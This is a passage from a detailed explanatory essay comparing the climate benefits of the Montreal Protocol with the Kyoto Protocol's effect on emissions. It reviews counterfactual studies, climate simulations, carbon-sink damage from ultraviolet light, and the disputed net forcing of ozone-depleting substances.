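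Most of that surplus came from the economic collapse of Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours in the early 1990s, not from the treaty. Their emissions had collapsed too, but their targets were still based on the higher, earlier level. Critics called the resulting spare allowances "hot air". Shishlov and colleagues put them at 2.2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of the surplus.

*Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (Morel and Shishlov, 2014) shows how easy this made the treaty to comply with. The 36 countries had promised a combined cut of 4 per cent and achieved 24 per cent, but 18.5 percentage points of that came before 1997, the year governments adopted Kyoto. Even with the United States and Canada included, the original signatories were already meeting their joint target in 1997 and needed only to avoid a later increase. The financial crisis then cut developed countries' emissions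 by another 1.5 billion tonnes a year between 2007 and 2009.

Compliance is therefore weak evidence of Kyoto's effect on emissions. Measuring that effect requires an estimate of what the same countries would have emitted without Kyoto, and researchers disagree on that estimate.

Grubb (2016), in *Kyoto Protocol Countries Achieved Full Compliance with Targets*, gives the most favourable reading. Emissions in the European Union and Japan in 2008–2012 were at least 20 per cent below the central projections made after 1997, at a cost of less than 0.1 per cent of GDP. But part of that gap must be due to the financial crisis, which forecasters in the late 1990s could not have known about.

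Other researchers have compared countries that had targets with places that did not. Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, built a synthetic twin for each of 15 Western countries with a target. The twin is a weighted average of places without one, with the weights chosen so that its emissions track the real country's as closely as possible before the treaty. Any gap that opens up afterwards is the estimated effect:

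effect in year t = Y₁ₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ

Y₁ₜ is the country's emissions in year t, Yⱼₜ is the emissions of comparison place j in that year, and wⱼ is that place's weight. American states made the best comparison because they are rich, had similar emission trends and were outside Kyoto. Almer and Winkler found no significant lasting effect in any of the 15 countries, whether they dated the treaty from its adoption, ratification or entry into force. The method did detect the effect of the Soviet collapse on Poland's emissions, so it can pick up a large change.

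Earlier studies found reductions of 7 to 10 per cent. Almer and Winkler argue that these results came from comparing industrialised countries with developing ones, whose emissions were already growing faster before Kyoto. Once they balanced the earlier trends, the effect disappeared. The published version of their paper, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, states the conclusion slightly more mildly, as "very little evidence" of a reduction.

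Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, then applied a version of the same method to the ratifying countries as a group and found emissions about 7 per cent lower than they would have been. Pooling the countries may explain the difference, because an effect of that size could easily be too small to distinguish from the normal variation in a single country's emissions. In the newest estimate, *International environment agreements and emissions reduction* (Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari, 2026) puts the reduction at about 9 per cent. This is weaker evidence about Kyoto's targets than it seems, because the estimate counts every country that ratified as affected, including China, which had no target.

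The lowest positive estimate comes from Kuriyama and Abe's *Ex-post assessment of the Kyoto Protocol* (2018). They credit Kyoto with about 0.95 billion tonnes of real reductions in total, mostly from projects in developing countries, and find no further effect in the countries with targets during 2008–2012. Velders and colleagues' figures imply that the Montreal Protocol was avoiding that much every month by 2010.

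The 36 countries were emitting about 9 billion tonnes a year. If Maamoun's estimate of 7 per cent is right, Kyoto was saving around 0.7 billion tonnes a year, and Montreal's benefit was roughly 15 times as large. The ozone treaty therefore compares more favourably with Kyoto's probable effect than with its target.

Velders and colleagues measured Montreal's effect the way Grubb measured Kyoto's, by subtracting actual emissions from a projection. Kyoto also does well by this method. The stricter method compares members with countries that stayed outside the treaty, but almost none stayed outside Montreal. ODS emissions fell so steeply that a stricter test would almost certainly detect Montreal's effect, but 15 is not a fair ratio because only Kyoto has faced such a test.

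### How much of the credit belongs to the treaty

The scenarios give a rough idea of how much consumers and early regulators had reduced emissions before the treaty. In 1988, when the treaty had had little time to take effect, actual emissions were 9.4 billion tonnes, against 12 to 18 billion in the no-warning scenario. Early action was therefore avoiding about 3 to 9 billion tonnes a year, more than the whole Kyoto target. Velders and colleagues avoid crediting this reduction to the treaty by starting the no-treaty scenario in 1987.

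The comparison scenario assumes no further national regulations, international agreements or public action of any kind after 1987. Even without the treaty, though, some governments would surely have gone further on their own, because scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 and these governments had already acted on spray cans with much weaker evidence. The 11 billion tonnes is therefore an estimate for all action on ODSs after 1987, of which the treaty was the largest part.

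Kyoto itself would probably have covered ODSs if the ozone treaty had not. Velders and colleagues do not adjust their figures for this, but an adjustment could matter a lot. If other measures had held ODS emissions at their 1988 level, the ozone treaty's saving in 2010 would be 9.4 − 1.4 = 8 billion tonnes. After the same deductions for ozone and HFCs, that leaves about 5.5 billion, a little under three times the Kyoto target. If other measures had cut ODS emissions to half their 1988 level by 2010, the ozone treaty's net saving would be about 1.7 billion tonnes, slightly less than the target.

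| ODS emissions in 2010 without the treaty | Net saving due to the treaty (billion tonnes) | Multiple of the Kyoto target |
|---|---|---|
| Grow by 2–3 per cent a year from 1987 | 9.7–12.5 | 5 to 6 |
| Stay at the 1988 level | about 5.5 | just under 3 |
| Fall to half the 1988 level | about 1.7 | just under 1 |

Without the Montreal Protocol, it seems unlikely that ODS emissions would have halved. Kyoto took effect only in 2005 and did not bind developing countries or the United States, and ODSs would have been harder to remove by then. It is more plausible that emissions would have held steady, particularly given national bans. A careful analyst might therefore credit the Montreal Protocol with emissions cuts about three times the Kyoto target, and treat five or six times as the upper end.

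Adding ODSs to Kyoto would have changed that treaty as well. Its targets applied to all the covered gases together, weighted by GWP, so a country could have met its target by closing CFC plants, without cutting its carbon dioxide emissions. Negotiators might have anticipated this and set tougher targets. There might not even have been a Kyoto Protocol of the same kind, since critics whom Almer and Winkler cite trace its design partly to the treaty on CFCs. The Kyoto target therefore becomes less useful as a fixed benchmark the further one follows the alternative history.

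### The long run

Velders did not want people to conclude that ozone policy could replace climate policy. He testified to the committee that the treaty's climate benefits would decrease as ODSs disappeared, while cuts in the gases it did not control had "a potentially much larger effect on the climate". His institute made the same point about cuts under Kyoto after 2012 in the summary it published with the paper.

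Velders was referring to the scope for new cuts, which was limited. Only about 1.4 billion tonnes a year of ODS emissions would remain in 2010, compared with roughly 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Velders and colleagues estimated that better containment, destroying old stocks and switching to safer substitutes could save another 1.2 billion tonnes a year by 2015, counting HFCs. The gap between the treaty and no-treaty scenarios keeps widening after 2010, but that widening comes from assumed growth, which becomes less certain every year.

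That reduction was still worthwhile, and the paper helped to secure some of it. In 2007, nine countries, including Mauritius, Micronesia and the United States, formally proposed faster limits on HCFCs, and several cited the paper, according to Fahey and Daniel. They estimated that the timetable agreed that September could avoid 12 to 15 billion tonnes of emissions in total, depending on which gases industry used instead.

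## Simulations of the climate without the treaty

Researchers simulate the world avoided in climate models to estimate how much warmer it would have become, and where, because avoided emissions alone are not enough to determine this. Their estimates of avoided global warming range from about 0.4°C by 2050 to 2.5°C by the end of the century. All the main simulations assume that ODSs would have kept growing by 3 or 3.5 per cent a year for decades, regardless of what happened to the ozone layer. This assumption is harder to believe for later dates.

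### How the simulations work

Researchers need two sets of runs that differ only in what the treaty changed. In one set, ODSs follow their real history and then decline, while the replacement gases increase. In the other, ODSs keep growing from a chosen year and the replacements never come into wide use. Carbon dioxide, methane and air pollution follow the same standard pathway in both sets, such as RCP4.5 for moderate emissions or RCP8.5 for very high ones. The number in each pathway's name is roughly the total forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre.

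The models simulate the atmosphere, oceans, land surface and sea ice, which exchange heat and water. Many do not simulate ozone chemistry because it takes so much computing, so researchers calculate the ozone loss in a separate chemistry model and feed the result into the climate model. Researchers also usually supply the concentration of each gas rather than its emissions.

Temperatures also vary by chance from year to year, so researchers repeat each run several times and average the results. The rest is subtraction:

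warming avoided = T(no treaty) − T(treaty)

T is each set's average temperature in the same year. Errors that affect both sets equally, such as a poor forecast of carbon dioxide, mostly cancel out. An error in the model's sensitivity to greenhouse gases remains, because a model that warms too easily also exaggerates the difference between the sets.

Extra simulations can separate the effects of CFCs from those of ozone loss. For example, researchers can simulate a collapse of the ozone layer while CFCs decline as they have under the treaty. This combination is chemically impossible, but comparing the result with simulations of the treaty isolates the cooling from lost ozone.

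### Warming avoided by 2050

Goyal and colleagues (2019) used an Australian model called ACCESS1.0. A panel that advises the treaty's members on the effects of ozone depletion reviewed their work in *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation, and interactions with climate change* (2020). They had the two main CFCs grow by 3 per cent a year from 1974, and took the matching ozone loss from an earlier simulation by Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*. Other gases followed RCP8.5. On average over five runs, the world had warmed by about 4°C by 2050 without the treaty and by about 3°C with it. The difference has three parts:

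1.4 (CFCs) − 0.3 (lost ozone) − 0.1 (replacement gases) = 1.0°C

The treaty prevents 1.4°C of warming from CFCs, but two effects offset part of this benefit. Without the treaty, ozone loss would have cooled the world by 0.3°C, though researchers still dispute that amount. The gases that replaced CFCs also add 0.1°C of warming.

The treaty prevents the most warming where global warming is strongest. By mid-century, it avoids 3 to 4°C of warming over most of the Arctic and 1.5 to 2°C over some land areas. With the treaty, the Arctic has about 26 per cent more sea ice in summer and 13 per cent more in winter, and its rain and snowfall increase by 28 per cent instead of 46 per cent.

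Goyal and colleagues also estimate that by 2019 the treaty had already avoided 0.5 to 1°C of warming over some land areas and much of the Arctic. These figures are less certain because the two histories had not diverged very far by then, and five runs are too few to average out all the natural variation in a single region.

England and Polvani (2023), in *The Montreal Protocol is delaying the occurrence of the first ice-free Arctic summer*, used an American model, CESM1, with ten runs in each set. In the runs without the treaty, concentrations of all the main ODSs grew by 3.5 per cent a year from 1985. By 2050 the world in these runs was 0.50°C warmer than with the treaty under RCP4.5, and 0.40°C warmer under RCP8.5. The Arctic was 0.88°C warmer under RCP4.5 and 0.78°C warmer under RCP8.5.

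England and Polvani mainly wanted to know when the Arctic Ocean would first be ice-free, which by convention means less than 1 million square kilometres of sea ice in September. Under RCP4.5, all ten runs without the treaty reached that point before any of the ten runs with it. They then resampled each set of runs 10,000 times and estimated that the treaty delays the first ice-free summer by almost 15 years. Under RCP8.5 the delay was 7.4 years, because the extra carbon dioxide melts the ice sooner even with the treaty. If emissions as high as RCP8.5 are now implausible, as some researchers argue, the treaty is delaying the first ice-free summer by at least a decade.

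Ozone loss did not noticeably change that date. England and Polvani ran an extra set of simulations in which ODSs grew but the ozone layer recovered, and the ice disappeared at about the same time. The cooling from ozone loss becomes substantial only after 2030, when little September ice would have been left to preserve.

England and Polvani used the same pathway and end date as Goyal and colleagues but found less than half as much global warming. Most of the difference probably comes from the models, since England and Polvani describe the growth of ODSs in the two studies as similar. An older simulation with comparable ODS growth also gave about 1°C by 2050, and WMO puts the range at 0.5 to 1°C.

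### Plants and the carbon they store

Neither team included the damage that extra ultraviolet light would have done to plants. Plants take in carbon dioxide as they grow, and much of that carbon stays in wood and soil for decades or longer. If plants grow less, more carbon dioxide stays in the air.

Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, estimated this effect by connecting several models, each of which used the results of the one before. CFCs grew by 3 per cent a year from 1974, and other gases followed RCP6.0, a pathway between the two already described. The calculation ran as follows:

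1. The ozone layer collapses worldwide in the 2040s. By 2100 it is 72 per cent thinner than with the treaty. Even over the tropics, it is thinner than it has ever been in the Antarctic ozone hole.
2. Ultraviolet light of the wavelengths that harm plants doubles by about 2050 and reaches 4.5 times its late twentieth-century level by 2100.
3. Each 10 per cent increase in this light cuts the carbon that plants take in by 3 per cent. By 2080–2099, the world's plants add only 12 billion tonnes of carbon a year through growth, compared with 77 billion with the treaty.
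4. Less plant matter reaches the soil, which also loses carbon. Over the century, the land loses 535 billion tonnes of carbon instead of gaining 45 billion, a difference of 580 billion.
5. Carbon dioxide reaches 827 parts per million instead of 636, which adds 0.85°C of warming.

The CFCs themselves add another 1.7°C in the same calculation, for a total of about 2.5°C. Parker and Young round the carbon part to 0.8°C in their plain-language account, *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol*.

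Young and colleagues found that the warmer climate alone, without the damage from ultraviolet light, would reduce the carbon stored on land by about 50 billion tonnes, because plants and soils release carbon faster when it is warm. They also accounted for the remaining plants growing better with more carbon dioxide. Without this effect, the extra warming would have been about 25 per cent larger.

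### How well experiments support the damage to plants

The 3 per cent figure is the slope of a line fitted to results from experiments in which researchers exposed plants from polar regions to extra ultraviolet light. The experiments went up to 50 per cent more ultraviolet light than normal for the weight of the plant above ground, and up to 100 per cent more for leaf area.

Three other reviews cover many more experiments and a much wider range of plants, but none fitted such a line. Young and colleagues therefore calculated a minimum response from each by assuming that every plant in a group had received the largest dose given to any of them. The results were broadly consistent with 3 per cent, although some were much lower.

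Field experiments rarely more than double ultraviolet light, a level the simulated world reaches around 2050. Most of the simulated carbon loss comes later, so the estimate relies on extrapolation. Stronger doses indoors often severely damage plants, which suggests that the extrapolation at least has the direction of the effect right. In *Interactive effects of changes in UV radiation and climate on terrestrial ecosystems* (2023), the ozone treaty's effects panel similarly concludes that most species cope with today's ultraviolet light but probably could not have tolerated the levels in a world without the treaty.

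Young and colleagues repeated the calculation with weaker and stronger plant responses to test how much the exact figure matters. Even when plants were only a tenth as sensitive, the land held 325 billion tonnes less carbon and the extra warming was 0.50°C, more than half the main result. Most experiments would not detect a response this weak, but it has a large effect here because small losses add up over decades and ultraviolet light increases enormously in this scenario. At the full 3 per cent, many plants have almost stopped growing by the end of the century, so making them more sensitive changes little.

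This makes the estimate less fragile than the thin evidence on high doses would suggest. But the tests vary only the strength of the response, not the model's other simplifications. The model keeps each type of vegetation where it was in 2010, so hardier species cannot spread into damaged areas. It also leaves out the faster breakdown of dead plant matter in strong sunlight, which would release more carbon dioxide. Young and colleagues call their result an "order-of-magnitude estimate", which seems fair.

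### Evidence from measured temperatures

Estrada, Perron and Martínez-López (2012), in *Statistically-derived contributions of diverse human influences to 20th century temperature changes*, looked for the treaty's effect without a climate model. They related measured temperatures to estimates of past forcing:

Tₜ = α + γFₜ + εₜ

Tₜ is the temperature in year t, Fₜ is the forcing, εₜ is natural variation, and γ is the warming that goes with each extra watt per square metre. The study first removed a slow natural cycle in the North Atlantic from the temperature record, then searched the temperature and forcing series for years in which the trend changed. Both began to climb much faster around 1960, which is good evidence that forcing drives the long-term trend. The estimate of γ was 0.35 to 0.40°C.

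They next looked for later changes in the forcing from individual gases. The forcing from CFC-11 stopped rising and began to fall in 1993, and the growth in forcing from CFC-12 slowed by 93 per cent in 1995. If both had continued along their earlier straight lines, total forcing in 2010 would have been 0.13 watts per square metre higher. Multiplying by γ gives the warming avoided:

0.13 × (0.35 to 0.40) ≈ 0.05°C

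Climate Central's *Ozone treaty accidentally slowed global warming* reported that the phase-down of CFCs avoided nearly 0.2°F (about 0.1°C) of warming. That figure appears to combine the effect of CFCs with that of a slowdown in methane growth, which Estrada and colleagues attribute mainly to changes in Asian farming.

The 0.05°C is small partly because Estrada and colleagues assumed a mild alternative, in which growth does not compound. With the same γ, the 0.20 to 0.25 watts per square metre that Velders and colleagues estimated for 2010 would correspond to 0.07 to 0.10°C.

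Even with measured temperatures, researchers still have to assume what would have happened without the treaty, though the measurements provide a check on how strongly the climate responds to forcing. The treaty's effect is barely visible in the temperatures themselves. Estrada and colleagues found a slowdown in the mid-1990s in NASA's global temperatures, but only when they left out the years before 1960. In a commentary on the published paper, Pretis and Allen (2013) warned that such variable temperatures are difficult to link to specific human actions.

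### Why the results differ

| Study | Method and pathway | Assumed history without the treaty | Date | Global warming avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estrada and colleagues | Measured temperatures | Forcing from two CFCs continues in a straight line | 2010 | about 0.05°C |
| England and Polvani | CESM1, RCP4.5 | ODSs grow 3.5 per cent a year from 1985 | 2050 | 0.50°C |
| England and Polvani | CESM1, RCP8.5 | ODSs grow 3.5 per cent a year from 1985 | 2050 | 0.40°C |
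| Goyal and colleagues | ACCESS1.0, RCP8.5 | Two CFCs grow 3 per cent a year from 1974 | 2050 | about 1.0°C |
| Young and colleagues, gases only | Linked models, RCP6.0 | CFCs grow 3 per cent a year from 1974 | 2080–2099 | 1.7°C |
| Young and colleagues, with lost carbon | Linked models, RCP6.0 | CFCs grow 3 per cent a year from 1974 | 2080–2099 | about 2.5°C |

Most of the spread in the warming estimates comes from their different end dates. A quantity that grows by 3 per cent a year more than triples between 2050 and 2090, and the loss of stored carbon becomes important only from the 2040s. The estimate of 2.5°C is therefore consistent with the 0.4 to 1°C estimated for 2050.

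The simulations all use nearly the same growth rate, so it accounts for little of the spread, but a different rate would change the results a great deal. In England and Polvani's scenario, ODS concentrations rise to 9.4 times their 1985 level by 2050, and their forcing reaches 2.2 watts per square metre. With growth of 2 per cent a year, concentrations would reach only 3.6 times their 1985 level. Forcing from these gases is roughly proportional to their concentration, so it would be about 0.85 watts per square metre, and the warming avoided would fall by more than half. England and Polvani estimate that with growth of 7 per cent, the first ice-free summer could have come as early as 2023.

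Both they and Goyal and colleagues describe their growth rates as cautious because the literature includes rates of up to 7 per cent. But Velders and colleagues used 7 per cent only in their no-warning scenario. Their no-treaty scenario used 2 to 3 per cent, which makes 3 or 3.5 per cent fairly high.

### Would the growth have continued?

Without the treaty, governments would have seen the damage long before the end of the century. According to *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (Chipperfield et al., 2015), the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40 per cent larger by 2013 than it actually was, and a second hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold winter of 2010–11.

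Without the treaty, people would also have been exposed to stronger sunburning light. McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements*, estimate that its strength at mid-latitudes would have risen by about 20 per cent since the early 1990s. The effects panel, in *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* (2023), estimates a rise of 10 to 20 per cent between 1996 and 2020 for most of the inhabited world, and about 25 per cent at the southern tip of South America.

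Governments signed the Montreal Protocol only two years after scientists reported a smaller ozone hole over an almost uninhabited continent. It is hard to imagine them letting CFC use grow for another ninety years while crops failed. Young and colleagues agree, writing that the damage to plants would probably have prompted action and that their results for 2100 were unlikely even without the treaty.

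Visible damage does not guarantee action, as the slow progress on carbon dioxide shows, but ODSs were a much easier problem. Parker and Young point out that relatively few companies used them and that safer replacements were available. Ozone loss also has a more obvious cause than a heatwave or a flood, which can happen without global warming.

Late action would still have left the world warmer, because the gases last so long. England and Polvani cite estimates that forcing from ODSs would have reached 0.8 to 0.9 watts per square metre by 2020 without the treaty, compared with an actual figure of about 0.38 for all halocarbons. With Estrada and colleagues' γ, that difference amounts to 0.15 to 0.2°C of warming, before subtracting the cooling from lost ozone. If governments had waited until 2020 and then stopped emissions quickly, much of that warming would remain in 2050.

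This rough calculation suggests that, compared with a treaty signed a generation later, the Montreal Protocol avoids perhaps 0.1 to 0.2°C of warming by mid-century, well below the 0.4 to 1°C in the simulations. A slower phase-out would raise the figure. It is still about as much warming as the Kyoto Protocol was meant to avoid by the same date, which was 0.12°C according to an estimate that Goyal and colleagues quote. The comparison would leave out most of the loss of stored carbon, because under the later treaty the ozone layer would have begun to recover before the worst damage to plants.

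## How far ozone loss and recovery cancel the benefit

Ozone loss has probably cancelled between half and two thirds of the direct warming from ODSs so far. Velders and colleagues deducted only a fifth for this effect in 2007, so the treaty's climate benefit is probably smaller than the best-known figures suggest. Some researchers find that the cancellation could be complete, which would mean past ODS emissions have had almost no net effect on the Earth's energy balance.

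Even then, the treaty could have avoided a lot of warming. The warming it avoided is a different quantity from the effect of the ODSs released so far and from the effect of their decline from now on, and estimates of the three are easy to confuse.

### Why lost ozone cools the surface

Ozone absorbs sunlight, as well as infrared rising from the surface, mostly at wavelengths near 9.6 micrometres. When some ozone disappears, the Earth absorbs a little less sunlight and more infrared escapes to space, which cools the planet. But with less ozone to heat it, the stratosphere gets colder and sends less infrared to space. This offsets about 80 per cent of the lost energy, according to a calculation cited in *Climate forcing due to future ozone changes* (Collins, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025).

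The cooling from lost ozone is therefore a small difference between two larger effects, which makes it hard to estimate. If the colder stratosphere made up for 60 per cent of the lost energy instead of 80, the remaining cooling would double.

Researchers have found a discrepancy of about that size. The usual method calculates the stratosphere's new temperature outside the climate model and assumes that the air there keeps moving as before. When Collins and colleagues instead calculated temperatures, water vapour and clouds inside the models, the forcing from ODS-driven ozone changes was about twice as large. They could not fully explain the difference.

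Two models that simulate the same amount of ozone loss can also give different forcings if the loss occurs at different heights, because a given amount of ozone has the most effect near the bottom of the stratosphere, where the air is coldest.

These effects reverse when ozone returns. The treaty cools the climate by reducing ODSs but also warms it by letting the ozone layer recover.

### The effect of ODSs released so far

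The IPCC's 2021 report gave two figures for the direct forcing of ODSs in 2019. One chapter put it at 0.354 watts per square metre, based on measured concentrations, and another at about 0.41, based on emissions. The second chapter's estimates of the chemical side effects bring the net forcing down to about 0.17:

0.41 (direct) − 0.162 (ozone) − 0.051 (methane) − 0.025 (airborne particles and clouds) ≈ 0.17

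Friedel and colleagues use this figure of 0.17. However, *The Net Effective Radiative Forcing From Ozone-Depleting Substances and Its Uncertainty* (Western, Shine and Collins, 2026) uses 0.071 ± 0.12, from the same chapter. The IPCC's two chapters also gave different estimates of ozone's effect. The estimate in the first was only −0.11 because it excluded UKESM1, a British model that simulates far too much ozone loss.

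Two studies by Morgenstern and colleagues tried to narrow the range using observations of total-column ozone, which is all the ozone between the ground and space. Climate models that simulate more ozone loss have a lower net forcing, so measurements of the real loss can indicate which models are more realistic. *Reappraisal of the climate impacts of ozone-depleting substances* (2020) estimated a net forcing of 0.04 watts per square metre, with a range from −0.05 to 0.13. The 2021 study refined the method and raised the estimate to 0.085 ± 0.059.

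Simulations of past temperatures had pointed to a much larger effect. Polvani and colleagues (2020) ran one climate model several times with and without the growth in ODSs. They found that global warming in the second half of the twentieth century would have been about 30 per cent smaller, and Arctic warming 50 per cent smaller, without that growth. Sigmond and colleagues (2023) also got 30 per cent for global warming from 1955 to 2005, using a different model and more runs.

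Friedel and colleagues argue that such a large share of the warming is hard to reconcile with a net forcing near zero. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because each of these studies used only one model, and repeated runs do not correct a model's errors. ODSs also warm the Arctic more than carbon dioxide does for the same forcing, as Western and colleagues point out, so forcing alone is an imperfect guide to temperature.

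### Checking the models against stratospheric ozone

Friedel and colleagues tried to resolve this question with six climate models that simulate ozone chemistry. They compared runs with the air of 1850 to runs with the same air plus the ODSs of 2014, holding the sea surface at its pre-industrial temperature in both. The difference in the Earth's energy balance is the net forcing, which includes the effect of any ozone that the added ODSs destroy.

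The models disagreed widely about how much ozone was lost between 1955–64 and 1996–2005. UKESM1 lost an unrealistic amount throughout the lower stratosphere, while the Japanese model, MRI-ESM2, lost little outside the Antarctic. Friedel and colleagues used this disagreement to their advantage by fitting a straight line through the six results:

F = y + s × ΔO

F is the net forcing, and ΔO is the change in ozone at altitudes of roughly 16 to 24 kilometres. The slope s is the change in forcing per unit change in ozone, and y is the forcing if no ozone were lost. The line fits well, with a correlation of about 0.9, and gives a y of 0.404 watts per square metre, which agrees with the IPCC's estimates of the direct forcing.

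They then put the observed ozone change into the equation in place of the simulated ones. For the whole period they had one usable record, a Japanese reconstruction of past weather called JRA-3Q, which gives:

0.404 (no ozone loss) − 0.208 (ozone loss) = 0.196

To allow for uncertainty in the models and observations, they repeated the calculation a million times with randomly varied inputs, which gave a 90 per cent range of 0.119 to 0.276.

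Friedel and colleagues also made the calculation for the late 1980s to the early 2000s, when satellites were measuring ozone. Three records gave central estimates between 0.22 and 0.34, and even the low ends of the ranges were between 0.08 and 0.15. Friedel and colleagues preferred the estimate of 0.222 from SWOOSH, which merges measurements from several satellites. They conclude that ODSs have almost certainly had a net warming effect, and that ozone loss has cancelled at most about half of the ODSs' direct forcing.

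#### Why they reject total-column ozone

Friedel and colleagues object that total-column ozone mixes two trends. ODSs have reduced ozone in the stratosphere, while air pollution from traffic and industry has increased it nearer the ground. A change in the total therefore doesn't measure the effect of ODSs alone.

The objection is sound, but it does not by itself explain why Morgenstern and colleagues got a lower forcing. The models also simulate the pollution, so the direction of the error depends on whether they produce too much or too little ozone near the ground. The choice of measure also explains only part of the gap. When Friedel and colleagues used total-column ozone, their satellite-era estimate fell from 0.222 to 0.149, still well above 0.085. They attribute the rest mainly to having more runs, and partly to differences in how the studies measured ozone changes.

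#### How much to trust the result

Six models are very few for fitting a line, and two of them, UKESM1 and MRI-ESM2, are far from the others. Friedel and colleagues used only five for the satellite period because they excluded a model that reacts too strongly to volcanic eruptions.

The longer record is not fully independent of the models either. Before 1979, JRA-3Q's ozone comes from a chemistry model that uses winds based on observations, corrected afterward for known errors. The same chemistry model is part of MRI-ESM2, which has the smallest ozone loss of the six. If some of the chemistry model's bias remains in JRA-3Q, the estimate of 0.196 is too high. SWOOSH contains only satellite measurements and gives a similar estimate, so the problem is probably not serious.

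The forcing runs may also have included some gases that do not harm ozone. *Indirect climate forcing from ozone depleting substances* (Collins, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instructions for these runs were to raise all halocarbons, including HFCs, to their 2014 levels. This could have added a few hundredths of a watt per square metre to Friedel and colleagues' estimate.

#### From forcing to temperature

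For temperature, Friedel and colleagues compared simulations of actual history with simulations in which ODSs stayed at their 1950 levels. The effect of ODSs ranged from 0.2°C of cooling to 0.2°C of warming, and only the two models with a negative net forcing showed cooling. A simple average would give UKESM1 as much influence as any other model, so they weighted each model by how closely it matched observed ozone:

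w = exp(−(m − o)² ÷ 2σ²)

Here m is the model's ozone change, o is the observed change and σ is the uncertainty in the observations. A model's influence falls quickly as m moves away from o. This step also adds an older American model, the one Polvani and colleagues had used.

The weighted average warming was 0.11°C with JRA-3Q and 0.14°C with SWOOSH, or around 20 per cent of global warming between about 1960 and 2000. That share is smaller than the 30 per cent in the two earlier studies, but both temperatures are higher than the 0.08°C implied by the IPCC's figures.

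### The effect on methane

Ozone loss also shortens the life of methane. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light into the lower atmosphere, where it helps to form hydroxyl, a reactive molecule that breaks methane down. Collins and colleagues, in their study of these indirect effects, estimate the resulting forcing at −0.066 watts per square metre, give or take 0.040. For ozone itself they use −0.326, which they derive from Morgenstern and colleagues' second study. Together these cancel the direct forcing of ODSs completely:

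0.354 (direct) − 0.326 (ozone) − 0.066 (methane) ≈ −0.04

The minus sign in the result means little. Collins and colleagues calculated the ozone figure by subtracting a direct forcing of 0.41 from Morgenstern and colleagues' net forcing, but then compared it with a direct forcing of 0.354. Using 0.41 both times gives a net forcing of about +0.02. Both results are well within the uncertainty, and Collins and colleagues claim only that the net forcing is consistent with zero.

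Friedel and colleagues accept that their estimate leaves out part of the methane effect. Five of their six models simulate the extra hydroxyl, but the runs fix methane levels at the surface, so those levels cannot fall as far as they should. They reply that the missing forcing is at most 0.06, too small to change their conclusion, and that the near-zero result depends on an ozone estimate they reject.

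This reply seems right. Subtracting 0.06 from their estimates leaves 0.14 to 0.16, close to the IPCC's 0.17, which already includes methane. The two groups disagree mainly about how much cooling comes from lost ozone, which they put at about 0.2 and 0.33. The two studies share an author, John Daniel, who also helped write the 2007 paper comparing the treaty with Kyoto.

Western and colleagues' estimate falls in between, with a net forcing of 0.11 in 2019 and a 90 per cent range from −0.02 to 0.26. They ran a much simpler climate model 100,000 times, varying its inputs within their known uncertainties, and found a 92 per cent chance that the net forcing is positive. Their result shows how wide the uncertainty is, but it is not independent evidence for the central figure, because they tuned the model to the IPCC's estimates, which still include UKESM1. In an earlier set of results from the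 six models, leaving out UKESM1 reduces the average cooling from ozone by about a quarter.

However, Western and colleagues calculated the ozone effect with the usual method, which may give only half the true value. The two problems bias the estimate in opposite directions. A net forcing between 0.1 and 0.2 fits most of the evidence, though a value near zero is possible.

The next official conclusions will come from WMO's 2026 assessment of the ozone layer, whose full report is due at the end of December. To be cited in it, a paper had to be accepted by a journal by 1 June 2026, according to NOAA's timetable. The studies by Friedel and colleagues and by Western and colleagues both met that deadline.

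### Which gases warm and which cool

The total hides large differences between gases. Collins and colleagues divided the indirect effects among individual ODSs according to how much chlorine and bromine each one releases in the stratosphere. One of their two methods gives these 100-year GWPs, in which a negative number means cooling:

| Gas | Direct warming | Lost ozone | Shorter methane lifetime | Net GWP |
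|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 6,565 | −7,437 | −1,706 | −2,577 |
| CFC-12 | 12,510 | −5,023 | −917 | 6,571 |
| HCFC-22 | 1,890 | −369 | −74 | 1,448 |
| Carbon tetrachloride (a solvent) | 2,213 | −6,596 | −1,598 | −5,981 |
| Halon-1211 | 2,052 | −59,009 | −14,605 | −71,562 |

CFC-11 destroys more ozone than CFC-12 because it has three chlorine atoms instead of two and breaks up about twice as fast in the stratosphere. It also absorbs less infrared over its lifetime, so it causes less direct warming to offset the cooling from ozone loss. Halon-1211 contains bromine, which makes its cooling from ozone loss far larger than its direct warming.

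These numbers depend on the disputed ozone forcing of −0.326, and the values in the ozone column are proportional to it. With Friedel and colleagues' value of about −0.21, the net GWP of CFC-12 rises to about 8,400 and that of CFC-11 to about 100, which is practically zero. Western and colleagues also find almost no net forcing from CFC-11 in 2019. They find that CFC-12 alone contributes 0.129 watts per square metre, more than all ODSs combined, because halons and solvents have a net cooling effect.

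The original treaty gave CFC-11 and CFC-12 equal weight, so a country that met its 1987 limit by giving up CFC-11 may have helped the ozone layer a great deal while doing almost nothing for the climate.

### The effect of their decline from now on

As ODSs slowly leave the atmosphere, their direct warming falls, but ozone returns and adds warming. Collins and colleagues used several climate models to estimate the warming from returning ozone between 2015 and 2050. In their runs, only changes in ozone could affect the simulated climate, and they separated the ozone changes due to ODSs from those due to air pollution.

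Ozone recovery due to falling ODSs adds 0.156 ± 0.071 watts per square metre (only 0.076 with the usual method). Pollution adds roughly as much again, bringing the total for ozone to 0.268 ± 0.084. That would make ozone the second-largest cause of further warming up to 2050, but only in a scenario with weak controls on air pollution, and the half due to pollution is unrelated to the treaty.

How much direct forcing will the decline in ODSs remove over the same years? A rough upper limit comes from assuming that all emissions stopped in 2015. Each gas then decays according to its lifetime τ:

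forcing removed = F × (1 − e^(−35 ÷ τ))

Western and colleagues' direct forcings for 2019 can stand in for those of 2015, since the total was changing very slowly.

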